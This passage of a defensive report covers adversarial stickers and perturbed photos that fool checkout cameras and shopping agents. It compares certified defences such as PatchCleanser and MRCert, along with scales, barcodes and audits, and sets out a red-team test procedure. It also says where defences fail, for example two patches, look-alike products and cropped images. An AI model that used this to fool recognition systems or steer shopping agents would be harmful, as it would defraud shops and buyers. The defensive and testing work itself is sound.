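|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74% | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 64% | 0.7 |
| 2.0 | 40% | 1.3 |
| 3.0 | 29% | 2.0 |

Most of the attacks on product photos described earlier could change every value by up to 8, which gives a perturbation length of about 12. The guarantee covers only much smaller perturbations. The model may still resist many larger ones, but there is no proof that it will.

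The test used only 100 photos, so sampling error alone could shift the percentages by up to about ten points. Each certificate also required running 10,000 noisy copies of a photo through both the diffusion model and the classifier, which rules the method out for live video. A marketplace could use it for a few valuable listings, but the certificates would only cover perturbations smaller than those a seller would probably use.

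### A guarantee against patches

PatchCleanser protects a classifier against one patch of limited size by covering parts of the picture with masks. The masks overlap so that at least one of them completely covers the patch, wherever it lies. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on the picture with each mask in turn. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If some labels differ from the majority, take each picture that produced one and add every mask to it in turn.
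3. If one of these pictures keeps its label under all the added masks, return that label. Otherwise, return the majority label.

Suppose a sticker makes the model label a wine bottle "milk" under most masks. One mask covers the sticker completely, and the model labels that picture "wine". The label stays "wine" when any second mask is added, so step 3 returns "wine". A picture labelled "milk" can't pass this test, because one of the second masks covers the sticker and changes the label. The guarantee holds for any photo that the model would label correctly under every pair of masks if there were no sticker.

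*PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to pictures with several labels, notes that using more masks takes more computation. With 36 masks, the model has to run 36 times even when all the labels agree. Checking the guarantee takes 666 runs, one for each mask and each pair of masks.

The table shows results on ImageNet. The PatchCleanser figures come from *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025). The others come from *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which compares its own method with PatchCURE, a related defense that is more efficient than PatchCleanser.

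| Defence | Share of picture covered by patch | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE | 0.5% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| PatchCURE | 2% | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | 0.5% | 81.3% | 57.8% |
| MRCert | 2% | 81.3% | 39.5% |

MRCert has lower certified accuracy because it is designed to certify labels for photos that may already contain a patch, which is harder. PatchCleanser and PatchCURE check the guarantee on a clean photo, but a shop doesn't know whether a photo it receives is clean. If a patch has fooled the underlying model, their check always fails, even when they recover the right label. MRCert uses up to four masks at once and can certify some of these labels.

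In a test with real attacks on 500 photos, using patches that covered 0.5% of the picture, MRCert returned a correct label with a certificate for 35.1% of the photos that had fooled the model. PatchCURE certified none of them. But PatchCURE labelled more of the 500 photos correctly (67.6% vs. 62.4%), so a shop that only wants the right label might prefer it. MRCert took 34 hours to certify ImageNet's 50,000 validation photos on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per photo.

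Look-alike products are a serious problem for masking. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) found that PatchCleanser could certify only 1.7% to 4.8% of traffic signs with normally trained models. A single mask can hide the small symbol that separates one sign from another. Training with masked pictures raised one model's certified accuracy from 4.8% to 60.0%. Two flavours of the same crisps may differ only in a small area, and if a mask hides all of it, no amount of training can enable the model to tell them apart.

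The size limit is also harder to meet if a system crops the picture to the product before classifying it, because a sticker then takes up a larger share of the picture. The grocery patch that Liu and colleagues tested covered 0.4% of the whole picture, which is within the limits in the table. But a sticker 5 centimetres square covers about 10% of a bottle that appears 8 centimetres wide and 30 centimetres tall.

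A thief could also use two stickers. Neither PatchCURE nor the smoothing method that Zhou and colleagues tested could certify any 224 × 224 pixel photo against two patches of 48 × 48 pixels.

Certified methods also exist for object detectors, but in tests by Zheng and colleagues they were less effective at keeping people detectable than NutNet, a defence with no guarantee. With one patch per scene on YOLOv3, the certified defence ObjectSeeker reached an average precision of 69.2, compared with 87.4 for NutNet. ObjectSeeker checks possible patch positions one after another, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches.

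### Scales, barcodes and tags

Some shops don't use scales or other sensors that a printed pattern can't fool, mainly because of cost. Na and colleagues write that companies are adopting ordinary colour cameras to make unmanned stores cheaper to install and run. The table covers these sensors, along with checks that need no extra hardware.

| Check | What it can stop | What can still get through | Tested against adversarial examples? |
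|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Hiding, and altering to a product of a different weight | Altering to a product of similar weight | Not in the cart or mock-store tests |
| Barcode that sets the price | Altering | An unscanned item hidden from the camera, or a swapped barcode | Not in the cart or mock-store tests |
| RFID tag | Hiding and altering | An item whose tag someone has removed or shielded | Not in the cart or mock-store tests |
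| Price check before a purchase | An agent buying something too expensive | A wrong product within the limit | Yes, it cut PriceBlind's success from 82% to 12% |
| Human review | Any attack, if the reviewer looks at the product itself | Items that no rule selects for review | X-Detect's tests stopped at the alert |
| Moderation of uploads | Hidden pictures and some faint perturbations | A perturbation that survives processing | In part, with compression and a transparency detector |

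A weight check works best when the two products differ in weight, as wine and milk do. It can't distinguish an expensive Merlot from a cheap one in the same kind of bottle. It also can't detect cherries misidentified as apples, because loose fruit can be sold in any weight. Very light goods can also go undetected. If the software ignores differences below 20 grams to avoid false alarms, it will miss a hidden memory card.

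The scale still makes the thief's task much harder, because the thief needs a product that is cheaper than the stolen one, about as heavy, and easy to imitate with a patch. In the mock store, patches could imitate only some products well.

When a barcode sets the price, the camera can check that the barcode matches the product. A thief can stick the barcode of a cheap wine on an expensive one without knowing anything about machine learning, but to pass the camera check, the thief also needs a patch that makes the system identify the bottle as that particular cheap wine. Making the system identify an item as a specific other product was the hardest attack in the mock store, so requiring the barcode and the image to match should stop most attempts.

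RFID requires a tag on every item, which is easier to justify for a jacket than for a yoghurt.

### Price limits and human review

A price limit caps the loss from each mistake. It suits a shopping agent, as in the PriceBlind test, but it is less useful at a checkout, where the sticker makes an expensive item look cheap and the recorded price stays well below any limit.

Many rules for human review rely on the model's label, which an attack can change. Suppose a shop sends every item above £50 to an attendant. If a sticker makes the model label a £60 wine as milk, the attendant never checks it. Something other than the model's label has to trigger the review, such as a security tag, a sensor on the shelf where the shop keeps expensive wine, or a mismatch between the camera's result and the weight on the scale.

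Random basket checks don't depend on the label the recognition system assigns. If staff check one basket in 20, a thief who makes 20 visits has a 64% chance of being checked at least once. The attack is then easy to discover, as long as the attendant looks at the product and doesn't just approve the label on the screen.

### Checking sellers' uploads

Marketplace moderators have a harder job, because a faint perturbation leaves the photo looking normal. They should compare the photo with the model's decision about it. A lamp filed under watches is an obvious error even if the photo looks normal. The comparison helps less with ranking attacks, where the photo, title and category may all be correct and only the product's position in the search results is wrong.

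Besides compressing uploads and removing their transparency, a marketplace can limit how often a seller may replace a photo. This slows a seller who tests versions on the live site, but it doesn't stop a transfer attack.

For expensive or often counterfeited goods, the marketplace can ask for evidence besides the photo, such as a manufacturer's invoice or a sample to inspect. That would slow down honest sellers too, so it makes most sense for new accounts and for products where a single fake can do serious harm.

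## How can an operator judge the risk and test a system?

An operator can judge the risk by comparing an adversarial attack with easier ways to cheat, and can test a system by having people try to cheat it at every stage from the basket to the receipt. The defences described so far take money or time, or reduce accuracy, so their value depends on how often attacks happen. Nobody has measured attack frequency well, but the evidence suggests that most fraudsters use much simpler tricks.

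### What attackers do when they face an image model

The best-known study of this question is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022). They searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. A keyword search can miss a report that describes a sticker attack without using either term, so they also looked at a working system.

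A security company runs that system, which uses several image classifiers to spot phishing pages, such as fake bank logins. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and flagged 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about half of these until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples, then studied each one closely. The attackers had changed the style of the name of the company they were imitating on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped it on 20. Some pages combined several tricks, and a person could do all of the tricks by hand.

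Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove how a given page was made. Their sample also contains only pages that left the system uncertain. It would miss a good adversarial example, because the system would confidently accept the page and nobody would send it for review.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best ones instead of computing gradients. Several of the query attacks on cloud services produce adversarial examples this way.

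*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) reviews eight cases that other sources had presented as real or practical attacks. Most came from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI run by the US non-profit MITRE. None involved a shop or a freight company, and several were academic experiments or weaknesses that researchers had reported to the affected company.

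In the case with the largest theft, criminals took $77 million from a Chinese tax office. MITRE describes this as an adversarial attack on a face recognition system, but according to Raff and colleagues, the criminals used stolen photos and deepfakes. A deepfake is a convincing picture of someone else, so it might fool a person too. Another ATLAS record, copied in PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, describes a physical attack on a commercial face recognition service, but MITRE's testers carried it out as an exercise. An operator who counts ATLAS entries without reading them would therefore overestimate the number of real attacks.

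### How people cheat shops now

Investigators linked two men to 51 thefts worth $362,844, or about $7,100 per theft, according to 95.5 WSB's *2 sentenced in $362K Walmart theft scheme across Georgia, other states* (September 2026). The men hid small, expensive goods in the boxes of larger products, resealed the boxes and paid for the product shown on the outside. Image recognition would not have caught this even if it had identified every box correctly, but a weight check might have.

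Other thieves get the scanner to read a cheaper barcode. blue News' *Brothers cheat Ikea and pay dearly for it* describes two men in Switzerland who pasted cheaper barcodes over the originals and scanned about 800 francs' worth of goods for 16 francs. In Florida, police accuse a man of holding a cheap item or barcode under an expensive product so that only the cheap one scanned. The store says he did this more than 35 times, according to WSVN's *63-year-old man used ‘ticket switching’ 35 times at self-checkout line*.

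Fraudsters have also begun to use AI-generated images. In Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge*, a bedding company describes a refund claim whose photo of torn sheets carried an AI watermark. TechRadar's *AI image tools*, written by an executive at the fraud-prevention company Forter, reports that the company stopped a $1.5 million refund operation over Christmas 2025. Forter sells protection against such fraud, but shop owners report the same problem. Media Drum World's *Shops face AI-faked photos of ‘broken’ goods in refund claims* (2026) quotes a maker of ceramic mugs who received a picture of fragments that "didn’t even add up to make a mug".

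These photos are meant to deceive people as well as software, so they aren't adversarial examples, but they show that fraudsters adopt image manipulation once a cheap tool does the difficult part. If someone published a printable patch that worked on a common checkout system, other thieves could likewise use it without understanding how it works.

Ordinary checkout errors make attacks harder to detect. A patch that makes wine register as milk, for example, could easily look like one of these errors. A 2026 University of Leicester study of 39 retailers found missed scans in 1% to 4.8% of self-checkout transactions, at an average cost of €2.50 each. Customers selected the wrong product from the on-screen list in about 0.2% of transactions, at a cost of €1.50 each. In 10,000 transactions, missed scans would cost between €250 and €1,200, and wrong selections about €30.

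### What a lack of reports can show

If adversarial stickers were already causing large losses at many shops, someone would probably have noticed a pattern. Investigators did find the resealed boxes and the swapped barcodes. The lack of well-known cases is therefore some evidence against widespread use, but little evidence against occasional use.

Retailers often can't tell whether a loss was theft or an accident. In the Leicester study, their estimates of the share of self-checkout losses due to theft ranged from 6% to 80%. A thief can also peel off a sticker after leaving the shop, and a perturbed listing photo looks normal to the people who would have to report it.

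How many errors a shop finds also depends on how thoroughly it checks. ECR Community's *Self-Checkout in Retail*, an older study, compared partial and full checks of customers who scan goods as they shop. Partial checks found an error 2.88% of the time, while full checks found errors in 43.4% of baskets. A shop that relied on partial checks would have missed most of the errors, even though they involved ordinary goods and visible barcodes.

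### Is an adversarial attack worth the effort?

For a dishonest shopper, swapping a barcode is usually a better option than using an adversarial patch. It takes only a printed label and works on any product whose price depends on the barcode. In the smart-cart test by Hofman and colleagues, attackers who knew nothing about the model fooled it only 28% of the time, even without a patch detector. At that rate, a sticker meant to save £20 would save £5.60 per attempt on average, and the thief would have trouble explaining its strange pattern.

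The comparison changes if the shop prices goods by appearance alone, or if a camera checks the barcode against the product. A patch may then be the easiest method left. Raff and colleagues expect this to happen generally as companies block the easier methods.

A seller has more to gain than a thief at a checkout because one altered photo can influence many buyers. Suppose 10,000 shopping agents a month see a product that earns the seller $2 per sale. If the altered photo raises the share that choose it by one percentage point, the seller earns an extra $200 a month. An effect too small to help the thief could therefore be profitable for the seller, and a small test would probably miss it.

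But sellers can reach just as many buyers with simpler tricks. In the PriceBlind test, printing "Best Deal" on a photo, which takes a minute, made commercial models choose an expensive product more often. The main advantage of a faint perturbation is that moderators can't see it, so it makes most sense for a seller in a marketplace that already removes misleading text. Raff and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of attacks on recommendation systems that documented no real cases, although shopping agents have appeared since then.

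A shipper can repeat a successful trick on every load, but the carrier knows who sent the goods and can bill them later. Declaring a false weight or size takes no technical skill. The patch that made full trailers look empty succeeded 30% of the time in simulation, when the attacker had full access to the model, and it would stay in the trailer as evidence. A shipper whose bill depends only on the camera might still be tempted to use one, but the carrier can remove most of the incentive by weighing some trailers.

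RAND, a US research organisation, similarly found that attacks that hide objects from military systems are difficult to design and deploy, and that other methods are often cheaper and more effective. Armies and shoplifters face different obstacles, so this finding supports the general reasoning more than it supports any estimate for shops.

### When does a robust model pay for itself?

Whether a robust model is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are, but also on how much more an error costs when an attacker causes it. Raff and colleagues take both into account. Leaving out the cost of training, a robust model and an ordinary one are equally good when

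p · (A − z) · c_attack = (1 − p) · z · c_ordinary

Here p is the share of inputs that attackers have altered, A is the ordinary model's accuracy, and z is the accuracy lost by making it robust. The two costs are the cost of an error caused by an attack and the cost of an ordinary error.

Suppose robust training lowers accuracy from 99% to 97% and attackers alter one item in 10,000. For the training to be worthwhile, an error caused by an attack would have to cost about 206 times as much as an ordinary one. If an ordinary error costs €1.50, that is about €310, far more than the price of most groceries. For a marketplace that might approve a dangerous counterfeit, the ratio could easily be higher than 206.

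The formula assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model and that no attack fools the robust one. Both assumptions favour the robust model, so the true threshold is higher. The weakest part of the formula is p, which Raff and colleagues set close to zero for attackers who know the whole model, based on their own judgement. A value near zero seems reasonable for a model kept private on a company's server, but less so for a shopping agent built on a model that anyone can download.

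### A test procedure

A test should imitate the fraud that the operator worries about. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on machine-learning security and found that only 20% experimented on real systems, so published success rates can't replace the operator's own test.

1. State the goal and the access. A useful goal is "leave with a £20 bottle and pay less than £5", because it covers the whole crime. The plan should list what the testers know about each component, including the resizing and the business rules, and whether they see labels, scores or only a receipt. It should also record their working time. In a contest to evade phishing detectors, the winners used only 320 queries but finished after 42 days, while the person in third place used 608 and finished after 12.

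2. Attack the whole pipeline. Testers should put real products under the real cameras, or upload photos through the normal seller page. Wu and colleagues showed how much an attack can lose in encoding and resizing. The operator should log which component stopped each attempt, since a scale that catches everything may be hiding a very weak model. If an outside company provides the recognition, the operator needs its permission first.

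3. Include controls. Each product should also go through the test with no sticker, with a plain sticker and with a sticker of random noise, both the same size and in the same place as the patch. For listing photos, the control is random noise of the same strength. Without these, nobody can tell a clever pattern from a covered label.

4. Adapt the attack to the defence. The testers should learn how the defence works and get time to defeat it. If gradients don't help them, they should also try random search or a smooth approximation of the defence, as Athalye and colleagues did with rounding. A failed attack is good evidence only if the same attack works once the defence is switched off.

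5. Hold out products and cameras. The testers should design patches with one set of products, cameras and lighting conditions and measure success on another. Otherwise the test measures how well a patch fits conditions that a thief couldn't reproduce. Patches made for one particular product need a separate test, because a thief may well buy that product and practise at home.

6. Report results per product and per transaction. The main figure should be the share of purchases in which the tester left with the goods and paid too little. An average over products would hide the few that are easy to imitate, as in the mock store.

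The operator should repeat the test when the model changes. Retraining may stop an old adversarial patch from working, but it could also make a different product easy to imitate.

### How many attempts are enough?

Suppose testers make 100 independent attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate may still be above zero. If it is r, the probability of 100 failures in a row is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

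r = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of attempts. If each attempt used a different, randomly chosen product, a rate of 3% could mean that every product fails 3% of the time, or that 3% of products fail every time. In the second case, a thief could reliably steal about 600 of the products in a shop that sells 20,000. After a first broad test, the operator should therefore run more attempts on the products that came closest to failing.

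Comparing a patch with a control also takes many attempts. If a plain sticker causes 10 errors in 100 attempts and an optimised patch causes 20, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 20 even if the pattern made no difference.

The same formula applies to false alarms. Hofman and colleagues recorded 1,700 videos without a patch. If a detector raises no false alarms in that many independent videos, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.18%. In a shop where customers place 10,000 items a day, that would be about 18 false alarms a day. Showing that the rate is below one a day would take about 30,000 videos with no false alarms.

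Repeated videos of the same product aren't fully independent, so the real uncertainty is greater than if they were. The cart study used 20 products. In the extreme case that every video of a product gives the same result, 1,700 videos would provide no more information than 20 trials, and the false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%.

Even with only 18 false alarms a day, about one alarm in 20 would be real if one customer a day used a patch and the detector caught 92% of patches. The attendant should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to rescan the item, without suggesting that the customer has done anything wrong. In the Leicester study, customers corrected themselves more than 80% of the time when the screen asked them to check or rescan an item.

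Random audits can provide the missing figure for p. If staff compare the goods with the receipt for 3,000 randomly chosen purchases, look for stickers and find no attack, attackers probably affect fewer than 0.1% of purchases.

### Legal duties

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The attacks that technical measures must address, where appropriate, include adversarial examples. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law.

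Ordinary product recognition isn't on the EU AI Act's Annex III list of high-risk uses, which covers areas such as biometrics, employment and access to essential services. A model that distinguishes wine from milk or ranks lamps in a search is therefore unlikely to count as high-risk. A shop's product-recognition cameras could fall under the high-risk rules if the shop also used them to identify suspected thieves by their faces or to evaluate its cashiers. A vision system that keeps a warehouse robot from hitting people is a less clear case, because the Act also treats some safety components as high-risk.

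An attacker may face criminal charges even if they deceive only a machine. The Swiss brothers' offence was fraudulent misuse of a data processing system. According to Media Drum World, section 2 of Britain's Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements made to a system or device as well as to a person. Using a sticker to make a checkout charge for milk may well fall under such laws, but the shop would have to show that the customer meant to deceive it, so it should keep the sticker and the video.
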